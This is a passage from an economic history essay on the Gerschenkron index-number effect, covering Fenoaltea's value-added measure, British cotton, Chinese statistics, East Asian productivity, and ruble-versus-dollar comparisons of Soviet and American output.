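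The average, the Fisher index, has a weaker meaning for production potential. If capacity to make the early mix grew by no more than the late-price index, and capacity to make the late mix grew by at least the early-price index, then capacity to make some mix in between grew by exactly the Fisher index. In the country with elliptical frontiers, that mix has about 26 tractors per 1,000 units of cloth, compared with 10 in year 0 and 67 in year 1. The Fisher index of 3.43 correctly measures the growth in capacity to make that mix, although the country did not make it in either year.

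The form of the average matters too, as Harrison's direct and chained Fisher indexes for Soviet machinery showed. Moorsteen's figures make it possible to divide both results, 33-fold and 43-fold growth, at 1937:

| | Prices used for 1928–37 | Growth 1928–37 (times) | Prices used for 1937–55 | Growth 1937–55 (times) | Growth 1928–55 (times) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 1928 and 1955 | 9.9 | 1928 and 1955 | 3.35 | 33 |
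| Chained | 1928 and 1937 | 12.6 | 1937 and 1955 | 3.40 | 43 |

Nearly all of the difference comes from the first nine years. Measuring growth in those years at 1937 prices (8.9 times) instead of 1955 prices (5.5 times) raises the final result by 27 percent. Using 1937 instead of 1928 prices for the later period adds only another 1.4 percent.

Moorsteen's theory gives some support to the chained index for the years before 1937. Growth at 1928 prices is a lower bound on the growth in capacity to produce the 1937 mix of goods, and growth at 1937 prices is an upper bound for the 1928 mix. Growth at 1955 prices is not a bound for either mix. The 1955 prices reflect cost reductions that Soviet factories had not yet achieved in 1937, so they are a poor guide to what the economy could have produced in the 1930s.

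The support does not extend to the whole 27 years. The first step in the chain measures growth in the capacity to make a mix of goods somewhere between the 1928 and 1937 mixes, and the second uses a mix between those of 1937 and 1955. Multiplying the two does not give the growth in capacity to make any one mix. Harrison makes a similar point about chained indexes in general, whose standard of value depends on how relative prices changed over the period.

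The chained figure better summarizes how fast Soviet machinery output grew along the way, because it values each period's growth at that period's prices. The original pair of figures is more informative than either average for directly comparing what the country could make in 1928 and in 1955. If Moorsteen's assumptions hold, capacity to make the 1955 mix of machinery grew at least 61-fold, and capacity to make the 1928 mix grew at most 18-fold.

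## Is the effect only a mistake about what "real" output means?

Moorsteen valued machines at fixed prices to get both of his growth figures, 61-fold and 18-fold. Fenoaltea, an economic historian who spent decades reconstructing Italy's past output, thinks no fixed set of prices can measure how much an industry has grown. He defines an industry's real product as the value of what it makes, converted into goods in general or into labor. He argues that the Gerschenkron effect would not exist if economists measured output that way.

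He blames the word "real". Economists began to contrast real with nominal values because of inflation, when money loses value but goods don't, so a fixed quantity of goods is a good standard. But when technical progress makes a single product cheaper, that product loses value relative to money. He notes that ten years earlier it would have been wiser to hoard cash than computer memory cards.

### Beaver and deer

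Fenoaltea's main example has two small hunting industries in a large economy where wages, the general price level and technology elsewhere stay the same. Labor is the only cost. Hunters then learn to imitate the beaver's mating call, which halves the time it takes to catch a beaver.

| | Beaver caught | Price of a beaver | Deer caught | Price of a deer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early period | 100 | $2 | 200 | $1 |
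| Late period | 200 | $1 | 200 | $1 |

Total output grows by half at early prices, from $400 to $600, and by a third at late prices, from $300 to $400. Yet each industry employs as many hunters as before and sells its catch for the same $200, which still buys the same amount of everything else. Fenoaltea concludes that neither industry has grown and that both indexes are too high.

On this view, the error is to count a beaver caught late in the period as equal to one caught early, when it is worth half as much. That treats two different goods as the same. Better weights for combining beaver with deer cannot correct this, because the error occurs before the two are combined.

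Fenoaltea had made the underlying argument more formally in *Real Value Added and the Measurement of Industrial Production* (1976). Economists accept current prices for comparing industries within one year, and by those prices the beaver and deer industries are equal in both periods. If beaver output had really doubled while deer output did not change, the two industries could not have been equal both times. The contradiction disappears if statisticians divide every industry's current value by the same price index, because a common divisor leaves the ratios within each year unchanged. Fenoaltea made this one of his five rules for measuring historical output in *Reconstructing The Past* (2020).

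To see what Fenoaltea's measure responds to, suppose that productivity doubles on average across the economy and wages double, while the general price level stays the same. Beaver hunters improve at the average rate, so a beaver still costs $2. Deer hunters do not improve, so a deer now costs $2 as well. The catch is the same as in the table, and the early-price and late-price indexes again show growth of a half and a third. But the catch is now worth $800 instead of $400, so by Fenoaltea's measure, in goods, real product has doubled and both indexes are too low.

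The hunters bring home the same animals in both stories, but Fenoaltea's measure shows no growth in one and a doubling in the other because of what happened in other industries. So it measures how much of everything else an industry's product can be exchanged for, which is a reasonable definition of the industry's size relative to the economy.

### Subtracting materials at fixed prices

Fixed prices cause more trouble when statisticians use them to measure value added. The standard method, double deflation, values output and materials at base-year prices and subtracts the materials from the output. National statistical agencies still use it, according to the Federal Reserve (2023). Fenoaltea gives the example of a linen industry that never changes and a steel industry that becomes more fuel-efficient.

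| | Linen, both years | Steel, year 0 | Steel, year 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 20 | 20 | 120 |
| Price of output | 20 | 100 | 30 |
| Materials used | 25 | 40 | 80 |
| Price of materials | 6 | 20 | 20 |
| Value added at current prices | 250 | 1,200 | 2,000 |

At early prices, steel's value added in year 1 is 12,000 − 1,600 = 10,400. The total for both industries rises from 1,450 to 10,650, a factor of 7.3. At late prices, steel's value added in year 0 is 600 − 800 = −200. The total rises from 50 to 2,250, a factor of 45. Steel became cheaper as its output grew, yet measured growth is faster at late prices, which is the opposite of the Gerschenkron effect.

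The figure is negative because steelmakers in year 0 used two units of fuel to make each unit of steel. At year 1's prices, two units of fuel cost 40 and one unit of steel sells for 30, so nobody facing those prices would have made steel that way. Bortkiewicz's identity still holds if materials count as negative output, but the negative weights make the covariance positive.

This is a stronger argument against double deflation than against the Gerschenkron effect. Before materials are subtracted, the two industries' output grows 5.2 times at early prices and 4.0 times at late prices, which is the usual pattern. The reversal, which Fenoaltea himself calls a curiosity, also depends on the late-price total for year 0 being close to zero. If linen and its materials cost five times as much, value added grows 4.8 times at early prices and 3.1 times at late prices.

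According to the World Economics Association, the OECD advises statisticians who get negative value added to use "superlative" index numbers. The Fisher index is one of these, but here it would still show growth of about 18 times, the geometric mean of 7.3 and 45. Measuring growth over shorter intervals would help more, because each year's production methods would then be valued at prices close to that year's. Fenoaltea's method avoids the problem altogether. If the general price level is stable, it shows value added growing from 1,450 to 2,250, or 1.55 times. The Soviet indexes of Nutter and Moorsteen also avoid the problem, because they add up outputs without subtracting materials.

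### Italian engineering in labor and in goods

Fenoaltea applies his measure to Italian engineering between 1871 and 1911. Because maintenance remained handwork, he assumes that a given amount of it took as much labor in 1871 as in 1911. At the 1911 wage for an unskilled industrial worker, 2.923 lire a day, maintenance was worth 51.3 million days of labor in 1871 and 82.1 million in 1911.

New production, which was all of the industry's work other than maintenance, was worth 121.5 million days in 1911. In 1871 it was worth 45/55 as much as maintenance at the prices of the time, or 42.0 million days. It grew 2.89 times in labor terms, compared with 10.4 times in quantity. The whole industry grew from 93.3 to 203.6 million days, or 2.18 times. These days are a unit of value that includes the return on machinery, not a count of hours worked. Over the same period, the amount a day's wage could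 buy of the goods workers consumed grew 2.14 times. Multiplying 2.18 by 2.14 gives the industry's growth measured in those goods.

| Standard | Growth, 1871–1911 (times) | Average growth a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1871 prices | 5.56 | 4.4% |
| Goods that workers bought | 4.67 | 3.9% |
| 1911 prices | 3.23 | 3.0% |
| Unskilled labor | 2.18 | 2.0% |

The best evidence for his approach is that fixed 1911 prices give the wrong division of the industry between maintenance and new production in 1871. At those prices, maintenance made up 81 percent of the industry's value added that year but only 58 percent of its employment, according to Fenoaltea (2015), in *The measurement of production movements*. That would mean repairers produced about three times as much value per head as people making new goods, even though both then worked mostly by hand.

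The 1871 prices also have a weakness, because nobody recorded them in the form he needed. He set new production's share at 45 percent because it employed about 42 percent of the workers and used slightly more machinery. With a share of 42 percent, growth would be about 5.3 times at 1871 prices and 2.3 times measured in labor. With 50 percent, the figures would be 6.0 and 2.0. The choice of share changes both figures, but no plausible share would bring them close together.

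Gerschenkron also measured Italian engineering by its consumption of iron and steel other than rails. Fenoaltea finds that the industry's metal consumption rose eightfold between 1861 and 1913, while its product, measured in labor, roughly doubled. Much of the industry's work was repair, which used little metal and grew slowly. New goods took far less labor per tonne as methods improved.

### Does choosing a standard remove the ambiguity?

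Fenoaltea's claim that both indexes are biased upward holds for Italian engineering only if labor is the standard. By the goods standard, growth of 4.67 times lies between the late-price figure of 3.23 and the early-price figure of 5.56, as the conventional view predicts. In his 2015 paper, Fenoaltea acknowledged that the 1911-price series is about right by that standard over 1861–1913, though he attributed this to chance.

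The choice of standard also affects measured growth more than the choice of prices. Growth measured in goods is 2.14 times growth measured in labor, whereas growth at early prices is 1.72 times growth at late prices. Fenoaltea accepts that the choice of standard is arbitrary but calls the ambiguity "irritating but not debilitating". He has a point, because switching standards, unlike switching price years, multiplies every industry's growth by the same factor and so preserves comparisons between industries.

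In 1976 Fenoaltea had recommended calculating both figures, which still leaves a historian with two growth rates. He thought the labor standard understates growth because labor becomes more valuable as living standards rise, and that the goods standard overstates it because people value goods less as goods become abundant.

The goods standard has a deeper problem for a whole economy. Converting value into "goods in general" requires a general price index, which needs weights. In the beaver story, the price level could be taken as given only because the two industries were small. Suppose instead that beaver and deer were all the economy produced. Nominal output stays at $400, while prices fall by a quarter if weighted by the early catch and by a third if weighted by the late one. Dividing nominal output by these indexes gives growth of one third and one half, respectively, the two figures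 he wanted to eliminate.

The same thing happens with Soviet national product, where dividing the rise in ruble value by a general price index gives back Bergson's 2.75 or 1.62, depending on the weights. Fenoaltea says in a footnote to his 1976 article that real gross national product (GNP) escapes the problems he was criticizing, which he considered specific to measures of separate industries. He also points out that the usual GNP price index has changing weights, which makes it hard to say what basket of goods the deflated figures represent. His case is therefore much stronger against the machinery figures than against Bergson's.

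Real national income can have many different values, depending on the choice of deflator. Kohli (2022) finds at least ten possible measures of real gross domestic income, based on different ways of calculating a country's gains from changes in its trade prices.

Measuring output in labor avoids the need for a basket of goods, but it can hide productivity growth. National product divided by the wage equals the number of workers divided by labor's share of income. If that share is constant, measured output grows only as fast as the workforce. A country whose workers all became twice as productive would show no growth, although they could consume twice as much.

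Fenoaltea would answer that the extra goods are worth less to people who already have plenty, especially if they mainly want to keep up with their neighbors. That is a serious objection to treating output as a measure of welfare, but not to treating it as a measure of production potential. The beaver hunters can catch 100 more animals with the same effort, and an army could use the pelts. Fenoaltea accepts physical measures for particular purposes, such as weight for goods that someone has to transport. Western governments that wanted to know how many tanks or tractors the Soviet Union could build had a similar purpose.

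### Sims's objection

No economist seems to have published a reply to Fenoaltea's 2019 article, and EconPapers lists only two citations of it. Alberto Baffigi, one of the scholars the article cites for the conventional view, commented the same year on a different essay by Fenoaltea. In that comment, *Stefano's Face* (Baffigi 2019), he agrees that economists construct GDP rather than observe it, but does not discuss the Gerschenkron effect.

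The 1976 version did draw a reply, *Remarks on Real Value Added*, from the American economist Christopher Sims (1977). Sims considered two industries that use no materials and whose customers always spend the same total amount, so that the price falls in proportion whenever output rises. Fenoaltea's measure would then never show one industry growing relative to the other, however much more it produced. The beaver industry is such a case. Its measured growth is zero because Fenoaltea assumed that the catch doubled when the price halved. If the catch had tripled, his measure would have shown growth of 50%.

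Sims also imagined industries in which every input and output stays fixed while relative prices change. He wrote that most economists would expect real value added to stay fixed too, but Fenoaltea's measure changes. Sims objected to the claim that the measure was better than the alternatives, but he did not reject it altogether and had used a similar one in his own work.

Fenoaltea (1977), in *Real Value Added Once Again*, accepted both results but denied that they were faults. He argued that industries should be measured by a common standard, just as men's heights should be measured in 12-inch feet and not in the length of each man's own foot. In 2019 he accepted that, by this standard, his beaver hunters' industry would grow if beaver became fashionable, even if they caught no more than before.

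Sims's examples show that the measure cannot separate producing more from charging more, though they do not show that it is inconsistent. Brondino, Fora Alcalde and Casaú Guirao similarly consider it unacceptable to measure productivity by purchasing power when studying physical changes. Garau, Lecca and Schirru (2009), in *Does deflation method matter for productivity measures?*, prefer a single deflator to double deflation, but they interpret the result as a transfer of purchasing power, part of which comes from market distortion.

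The distinction still matters for Italy. *Italian Industry and Productivity. Going Beyond the Mainstream View*, published by the country's main industry association, Confindustria, argues that Italian industry looks weak only at constant prices. At current prices, its value added kept pace with Germany's until the sovereign debt crisis. Either better products or higher prices for the same products could explain the difference, and current values alone are not enough to tell which.

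Fenoaltea's 1976 article deals with part of this problem by excluding monopoly profits and industry-specific taxes from the value of production. That correction would be very hard to make for the Soviet Union, where officials set most prices. If a ministry doubled the price of steel and nothing else changed, the steel industry would seem to grow by his measure without producing more steel, whereas an index at fixed prices would not change.

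## Did the effect appear in Britain, China and other East Asian economies?

The Gerschenkron effect is easy to find in the British cotton industry, but it explains little of the dispute over how fast British industry as a whole grew before 1801. The disputes over China's growth are mostly about other faults in the data. The argument over productivity in Singapore, South Korea and their neighbors is about the prices of labor and capital, not the prices of goods.

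### Cotton in Britain

British cotton output grew by 2,200 percent between 1770 and 1815 and iron output by 350 percent, while most other industries grew by 40 to 200 percent. *There was an Industrial Revolution, and it was slow*, an essay on the debate among economic historians, gives these figures in its account of work by Knick Harley. Cotton also became much cheaper as machines took over the spinning. Soviet tractors later fell in price too while their output rose rapidly.

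Phyllis Deane and W. A. Cole's book laid the statistical foundations for the view that British growth sped up sharply in the late eighteenth century. They appear to have weighted cotton and other textiles by their shares of value added in 1801. Harley (1982), in *British Industrialization Before 1841*, objects that these weights do not reflect the later fall in cotton's relative price. By 1841 cotton made up about three-quarters of the textile index but only about 40 percent of textile value added.

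Those two shares imply that value added per unit of cotton fell by about 78 percent relative to other textiles. With the 1801 weights, cotton output in 1841 was three times as large as the output of all other textiles, but by actual value added it was only two-thirds as large (40 ÷ 60).

The size of the Gerschenkron effect also depends on how important cotton was at the start. If cotton made up a third of textile value added in 1801, the late-to-early ratio for textiles between 1801 and 1841 would be 0.56. The ratio would be 0.49 with a starting share of 20 percent and 0.60 with a share of 40 percent. Bergson's ratio for Soviet national product between 1928 and 1937 was 0.59, so the effect in British textiles was about as large, though it took forty years instead of nine.

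Harley concludes that the Deane and Cole index exaggerates the growth of textiles after the Napoleonic Wars, which follows if late prices are the right ones to use. Under Moorsteen's theory, Britain's capacity to make the cotton-heavy mix of goods of 1841 would have grown at least as much as an index with 1801 weights shows. The index would exaggerate only the growth of Britain's capacity to make the 1801 mix.

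Historians also disagree about how far cotton prices fell, partly because there were different kinds of cotton cloth. The economic historian Deirdre McCloskey compared a piece of cloth that sold for 70 or 80 shillings in the 1780s with one that sold for about 5 shillings in the 1850s, a fall of about 93 percent. Harley thinks the earlier piece was a fancy muslin and the later one an ordinary calico. Muslin took four times as long to weave and seems to have cost about four times as much. Dividing the earlier price by four reduces the fall to about 73 percent, which implies much slower progress in the industry.

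Javier Cuenca Esteban used customs records to argue that Harley and his fellow revisionist Nicholas Crafts had understated the growth of cotton output. By his estimate, the price of cotton cloth fell by nearly a third between 1770 and 1801 and by nearly half between 1801 and 1815, even though the war almost doubled the cost of living. Relative to other goods, the price of cotton cloth would have fallen by more than four-fifths in 45 years.

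If the price of cotton cloth fell more steeply, a given value of cloth sold in 1815 represents more cloth, so cotton output grew faster. The gap between growth measured at early and late prices is also wider. Harley and Crafts criticized Cuenca Esteban's prices, which were based on partial information and several assumptions.

### Industries without records

Harley and other revisionists most directly challenged an index covering the whole of industry, which the German economist Walther Hoffmann compiled in the 1930s. *A Plea for Errors* (Feinstein and Thomas 2001) explains that Hoffmann divided the years from 1700 to 1913 into six periods, gave each its own weights and linked the results. He used weights from 1783 for the years up to 1800, from 1812 for the next thirty years and from 1850 for the thirty after that. Each set of weights therefore had less time to go out of date than the 1926/27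 prices in the Soviet index, which limited the Gerschenkron effect.

A bigger problem with Hoffmann's index was that he had no output figures for many industries. The industries with figures accounted for only 43 percent of industrial production in 1780. He divided the weights of the missing industries among the others, so coal, for example, counted for 13.9 percent of the 1780 index instead of 6 percent. In effect, he assumed that the missing industries had grown as fast as the ones he could measure.

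The industries with good records included the fastest-growing ones. According to Harley's critique, Hoffmann's method doubled the weights of cotton and iron from 6 to 12 percent each. A simplified calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose cotton output rose 23-fold between 1770 and 1815, as the 2,200 percent figure implies, and all other output doubled.

| Cotton's share of output at the start | Growth of all industry, 1770–1815 (times) | Average growth a year |
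|---|---|---|
| 2% | 2.4 | 2.0% |
| 6% | 3.3 | 2.7% |
| 12% | 4.5 | 3.4% |

The 2 percent in the table is close to an estimate for 1783 by David MacPherson, a writer of the time, whose total left out building, food and drink. Hoffmann's actual index changed its weights over time, so its error would have been smaller than the table suggests. But the choice of price year did not cause the doubling from 6 to 12 percent, which would have happened even if cotton had never become cheaper.

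Feinstein and Thomas tested how much of the dispute comes from the missing industries. Allowing for errors in Hoffmann's data, they estimate that growth by his index was between 3.2 and 4.4 percent a year from 1780 to 1801. When they assumed that the industries without figures had grown at the average rate for industries other than cotton and iron, the range fell to 1.2 to 2.5 percent. The revisionists' estimates are all about 1.9 percent, close to the middle of the new range. This assumption alone is therefore enough to explain most of the difference for those years, without any change of prices.

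The revised growth rates have stayed low. Harley estimated 1.5 to 1.7 percent a year for 1770–1815 and 2.9 to 3.3 percent for 1815–41, about a third slower than the earlier estimates. Crafts found 2.15 percent for 1770–1815 in his 1985 book, but he and two colleagues reduced this to 1.4 percent in 1989. Slower growth also implies a higher starting point. Working back from a known level of output in the nineteenth century, Harley found that industrial output in the mid-eighteenth century must have been nearly twice as high as historians had assumed.

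Feinstein and Thomas thought most of Hoffmann's early weights could be wrong by 50 percent or more, but only cotton's weight added much to the overall error. The weights must add up to one, so if one industry counts for too much, the others count for too little. These errors hardly change the total when industries grow at similar rates, but cotton grew much faster than the rest.

The revisionists may have overcorrected, because they too had to guess about industries without records. Feinstein and Thomas point out that the revised indexes leave out clothing, the largest of these industries, which clearly grew faster than industry as a whole. Maxine Berg and Pat Hudson objected in 1992 that the indexes also omitted glass, pottery, chemicals and metalworking, which had changed a great deal. Peter Temin added that Britain exported many of these goods, which would be surprising if only cotton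 and iron had become more productive. Crafts and Harley replied with a trade model in which Britain could export such goods despite slow progress outside cotton and iron. Better price data would not settle this argument, since it is about how much the unrecorded industries produced.

### China's comparable prices

China adopted Soviet methods of national accounting along with central planning. Its factories reported their output at what officials called comparable prices, fixed price lists like the Soviet plan prices. The statistical authorities replaced the original 1952 list with successive lists based on prices in 1957, 1970, 1980 and 1990. In the early 2000s they dropped the lists and began to calculate real industrial output by dividing its current value by price indexes.

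The longest gap between two of China's price lists was thirteen years, while the Soviet Union used 1926/27 prices until the end of 1950. The Gerschenkron effect should therefore have been weaker in the official Chinese figures than in the Soviet ones. But new products could enter the Chinese figures at prices that included recent inflation, as they had in the Soviet figures.

Early-price weights, hidden inflation and reports of goods that were never made can each make growth look too fast in such figures. Using more recent weights narrows the gap between early-price and late-price growth but doesn't correct for hidden inflation or false reports.

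Wu (2011), in *Accounting for China's Growth in 1952-2008*, blames the conflicting estimates of Chinese growth on faults in the official data, which include inconsistent definitions, methods inherited from central planning, and fabrication. In one case, the value added of industrial firms above a certain size exceeded the national accounts' total for all industry. This must be a problem of reporting or definition rather than a Gerschenkron effect, because a part cannot be larger than the whole, whichever prices are used.

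### Wu's index of physical output

Harry Wu, an economist at Hitotsubashi University in Tokyo, had earlier built an index of Chinese industry from the quantities of individual products, as Nutter had done for the Soviet Union. He valued the products at 1987 prices. The index avoids hidden inflation because it does not depend on official figures for price growth, though false reports of quantities could still distort it. Wu takes the results as evidence that official statistics exaggerated industrial growth.

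Fixed 1987 prices would normally make growth look slower before 1987 and faster afterwards. Critics objected that these prices had the usual fault of a Laspeyres index, but that applies only to the period after 1987, for which 1987 is an early year. The invented country of tractors and cloth shows how large this error can be. At the halfway point, it made 30 tractors priced at 50 each and 1,100 units of cloth priced at 1 each.

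| | Growth in the first half (times) | Growth in the second half (times) |
|---|---|---|
| Prices of the halfway point throughout | 1.73 | 2.00 |
| Fisher index for each half | 1.89 | 1.86 |

Growth seems to speed up when measured at fixed midpoint prices, but it hardly changes in the Fisher indexes. This matters for judging whether China's market reforms, which began in 1978, made industry grow faster. If the fast-growing products were becoming relatively cheaper, an index at 1987 prices would tend to understate growth from 1978 to 1987 and overstate it later.

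The objection about the price year does not support the official figures for the years after 1987. If Wu's index overstated growth in those years because it used early prices, true growth was even further below the official rate. The objection is stronger for the years before 1987, because using later prices may have made his growth rates too low. Wu and Ximing Yue tested for the bias in 2000, and Wu's 2011 study used several sets of weights instead of one.

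Wu also stopped assuming that value added was a fixed share of each industry's gross output. Suppose a factory's output rises from 100 to 200 while its value added, which is output minus the cost of materials, falls from 40 to 30 percent of output. Value added then rises only from 40 to 60, but an index that holds the share at 40 percent would double. He took the changing shares from Chinese input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from the others.

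Carsten Holz and Thomas Rawski, two economists who study China, raised a different objection, that counting products misses improvements in their quality. This would make Wu's index too low, so the official figures could be closer to the truth than he allows.

Wu examined this problem in 2011 and rejected it as an explanation for his lower growth rates. The Soviet evidence is a reason for caution, because Moorsteen's detailed allowances for better models led to much higher estimates of machinery output than Nutter's simpler counts. Many kinds of goods made by China's industry after 1978 changed quickly, so a count of products could easily miss much of its growth. The problem should be smaller for coal, cement or electricity than for machinery and electronics.

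### The problem of services

Much of the argument over China concerns services, where output is harder to measure than in manufacturing. The old accounts left out most services to households and most government services, which Marxist theory treated as unproductive. The official figures that now cover them imply that output per worker in these "non-material" services rose 6.1 percent a year between 1978 and 2008, or nearly sixfold over the period. Wu considers such growth unheard of in normal conditions, since teaching, nursing and administration depend heavily on labor.

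Angus Maddison, a historian of economic growth who worked with Wu, assumed instead that output per worker in these services did not grow at all. Holz contested this assumption, and Wu tested how much his own results depended on it. Zero is probably too low for a period in which offices and banks acquired computers, but 6.1 percent seems too high for services as a whole.

The choice affects both the growth rate and the measured change in relative prices. In a hypothetical country, industrial output rises tenfold over thirty years while industrial prices stay the same. Industry makes up 80 percent of output at the start. The value of services rises twentyfold, and the number of people working in them doubles.

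| Output per service worker | Price of services (times) | Growth at early prices (times) | Growth at late prices (times) | Late ÷ early |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | 10 | 8.4 | 4.3 | 0.51 |
| Sixfold increase | 1.7 | 10.4 | 10.6 | 1.02 |

If service workers became no more productive, the volume of services only doubled, and the rest of the rise in their value came from a tenfold increase in price. In that case, industry grew faster than services and became relatively cheaper, which produces a large Gerschenkron effect. If service workers' productivity rose sixfold, services grew slightly faster than industry and also became more expensive, so the effect reverses slightly.

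The quantities of steel and the number of teachers are the same in both rows. Whether China's total output had a large Gerschenkron effect may therefore depend on service productivity, which statisticians mostly assume rather than measure, at least where services have no market price. Over this period, this assumption matters more than the choice between early and late prices, because it can change the direction of the effect as well as its size.

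### How productive was Chinese growth?

Estimates of growth in China's total factor productivity, or output per unit of labor and capital combined, differ as widely as the Soviet ones did. In Wu's survey, the highest estimates for the reform period up to 2004 or 2005 are 3.6 and 3.8 percent a year. Alwyn Young, who left out agriculture, found 1.4 percent for 1978–98. Estimates for shorter periods differ just as widely, with different economists finding 3.9 and 1.1 percent for roughly the same years up to the mid-1990s.

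Wu estimates that productivity grew 0.3 percent a year in the reform period after all his adjustments, compared with 3.1 percent in the official data without any major adjustment. Over thirty years, the same labor and capital would produce 2.5 times as much at the official rate but only 9 percent more at Wu's.

Wu changed the data on services, industrial output, capital, education and employment at the same time, so this difference should not be attributed to the Gerschenkron effect. Not all of his adjustments lower productivity. One official employment series jumped 17 percent between 1989 and 1990, compared with 1.5 percent in another, because the population census was inconsistent with the ordinary labor reports. Removing a false jump of that size would by itself raise productivity growth over thirty years by about a quarter of a percentage point a year, if labor received half of national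 income.

Prices create a further difficulty, similar to the one Bergson faced. Wu argues that China's growth was partly subsidized because producers paid too little for labor, land, energy and damage to the environment. If so, neither early nor late Chinese prices would measure production potential accurately. Market reforms may also have moved relative prices closer to costs, in which case some of the price changes that enter the Gerschenkron effect came from policy rather than technical progress.

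### Labor and capital in East Asia

In the early 1990s, Young found that productivity growth contributed surprisingly little to the rise of East Asia's newly industrialized economies, usually taken to be Hong Kong, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan. The economist Paul Krugman popularized this idea, arguing that Asian growth came more from perspiration than from inspiration. On this view, these economies grew mainly because more people worked and each worker had far more equipment.

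In such estimates, economists usually weight the growth of labor and capital by their shares of national income. These weights greatly affect the results when capital grows much faster than labor, because a larger weight on capital attributes more of the growth to capital and less to productivity.

Richard Nelson and Howard Pack, Dani Rodrik, and Chang-Tai Hsieh argued that this method would understate productivity growth in East Asia if producers found it hard to replace workers with machines and if technical progress was labor-augmenting. Economists express the first condition as an elasticity of substitution below one. The second means that technical progress has the same effect as giving each employer more workers.

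Young replied in *Paasche vs. Laspeyres* that their argument raises a late-weighted (Paasche) measure of productivity but lowers an early-weighted (Laspeyres) one. In a simple example, a country's capital quadruples while its workforce stays the same, and new technology makes each worker as effective as four. Output also quadruples, and capital receives half of national income in both years. By the usual method, the extra capital raises output by a factor of √4, or 2, so productivity must account for the other factor of 2.

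Now suppose that machines and workers are poor substitutes. Let output be 2KE ÷ (K + E), where K is capital and E is the workforce measured in old-style workers. This function has an elasticity of substitution of one half. Both K and E rise from 1 to 4. With the old technology, the larger capital stock would have raised output only from 1 to 1.6, because there would have been too few effective workers to use it. The new technology then raised output from 1.6 to 4, a factor of 2.5. By this measure the usual result of 2 is too low, as the critics argue.

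The calculation can also start from the early capital stock. With K still at 1, the new technology would have raised output only from 1 to 1.6, because the more effective workers would have had too little equipment. Quadrupling the capital would then have raised output from 1.6 to 4. By this measure technology contributed a factor of 1.6, and the usual result is too *high*.

| Elasticity of substitution | Productivity growth with early inputs (times) | Productivity growth with late inputs (times) | Usual method (times) |
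|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.0 |
| 0 | 1.0 | 4.0 | 2.0 |

When the elasticity is one, technology contributes the same amount whichever inputs it is applied to. When it is zero, machines and workers are useful only in fixed proportions, so the new technology adds nothing to the output of the early capital stock but quadruples the output of the late one. In every row the usual method gives the geometric mean of the two measures, though with less symmetrical numbers this might not hold exactly.

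The prices of labor and capital connect this to the Gerschenkron effect. With an elasticity of one half and the old technology, a fourfold rise in capital would have lowered the return on each machine enough to cut capital's share of income from 50 to 20 percent. With the new technology and the old capital stock, its share would have been 80 percent. Economists observe only the 50 percent recorded in both years. The share stayed the same because more capital lowered it while better technology raised it, so a stable share does not show that machines can easily replace workers.

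Both problems therefore have more than one correct answer when relative prices change. In Moorsteen's theory, growth in capacity depends on whether it is measured for the early or the late mix of goods, and in the dispute over East Asia, technical progress likewise depends on whether it is measured for the early or the late mix of labor and capital. The dispute is about how much growth to attribute to capital and how much to technology, since output quadruples in every row of the table. A Gerschenkron effect in the output figures would be a separate source of uncertainty.

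Young's reply weakens the critics' case but does not refute it. The critics were right that the usual method can miss a large part of what new technology adds to a modern capital stock, and that contribution may be the more useful thing to know about an economy that already has such a stock. *Paasche vs. Laspeyres* also sets out the conditions under which the usual method consistently underestimates productivity growth. Young's result cannot show whether South Korean or Taiwanese output grew faster at early prices than at late ones, because that would require valuing the same output series at the prices of two different years.

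## Does the same effect arise when two countries are compared?

The Gerschenkron effect appears between countries as well as between years. A country tends to make more of what is cheap there, so its relative output usually looks larger at another country's prices than at its own. Bortkiewicz's identity still applies, with the two countries replacing the early and late years.

In *Rubles Versus Dollars*, Greenslade explained this effect to fellow intelligence analysts in the early 1960s with an example of two countries that make only wine and beer.

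| | Liters of wine (millions) | Price of a liter of wine | Liters of beer (millions) | Price of a liter of beer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country F | 10 | 2 francs | 3 | 3 francs |
| Country G | 5 | 2 marks | 10 | 1 mark |

In francs, F's output is worth 29 million and G's is worth 40 million, so G's is 38 percent larger. In marks, F's output is worth 23 million and G's is worth 20 million, so G's is 13 percent smaller. Each country has the larger output when both are valued at the other's prices. By the geometric mean of the two comparisons, G's output is about 10 percent larger.

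### Soviet output in rubles and dollars

Bergson compared the national products of the Soviet Union and the United States in both rubles and dollars for 1955 and extended the results to 1965. The table uses his adjusted rubles. He did not publish the geometric means, which are calculated from his figures.

| Soviet output as a percentage of American output | Rubles | Dollars | Geometric mean |
|---|---|---|---|
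| National product, 1955 | 27.5 | 45.2 | 35 |
| National product, 1965 | 35.0 | 57.5 | 45 |
| Consumption, 1955 | 22.5 | 36.8 | 29 |
| Consumption, 1965 | 24.4 | 40.3 | 31 |
| Investment, defense and administration, 1955 | 43.0 | 62.6 | 52 |
| Investment, defense and administration, 1965 | 72.7 | 98.1 | 84 |

For national product in 1955, the ruble figure is 61 percent of the dollar figure. The gap is about as wide as the one Bergson found between Soviet growth at 1937 costs and at 1928 costs. The ratio is the same in 1965 only because Bergson multiplied both 1955 figures by the same estimate of relative growth, so the 1965 figures cannot be used to tell whether the gap had narrowed.

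Cheap machines explain only part of the gap. The Soviet Union also employed many doctors, teachers, officials and soldiers, whose pay was very low relative to the prices of goods. Their services made up 13 percent of Soviet national product in adjusted rubles but 31 percent in dollars. Without these services, Soviet output was 24.4 percent of the American level in rubles and 34.1 percent in dollars, and the gap between the two measures was about a third smaller (in logarithms). Bergson assumed that a Soviet employee in these services did as much as an American one. If that assumption was too generous, it inflated the dollar figure more than the ruble figure.

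A similar gap appeared in Italy, a market economy. Italian output per person in 1955 was 24 percent of the American level at Italian prices and 35 percent at American prices. The Soviet figures were 23 percent at Soviet prices and 38 percent at American prices.

Under Moorsteen's theory, the dollar figure measures relative capacity to make the Soviet mix of goods, and the ruble figure measures relative capacity to make the American mix. The economist Dan Usher, commenting on Bergson's study, pointed out that these are "the wrong limits". If production frontiers bulge outward, the United States could have made at most 2.2 times the Soviet mix, and the Soviet Union at most 27.5 percent of the American mix, but the figures set no lower limit in either case. Bergson replied that an index can be a good approximation even when it is a limit on only one side. That is true, but how good it is depends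 on the shape of the frontiers, which he admitted nobody knew with any certainty.

### Why the choice mattered in the Cold War

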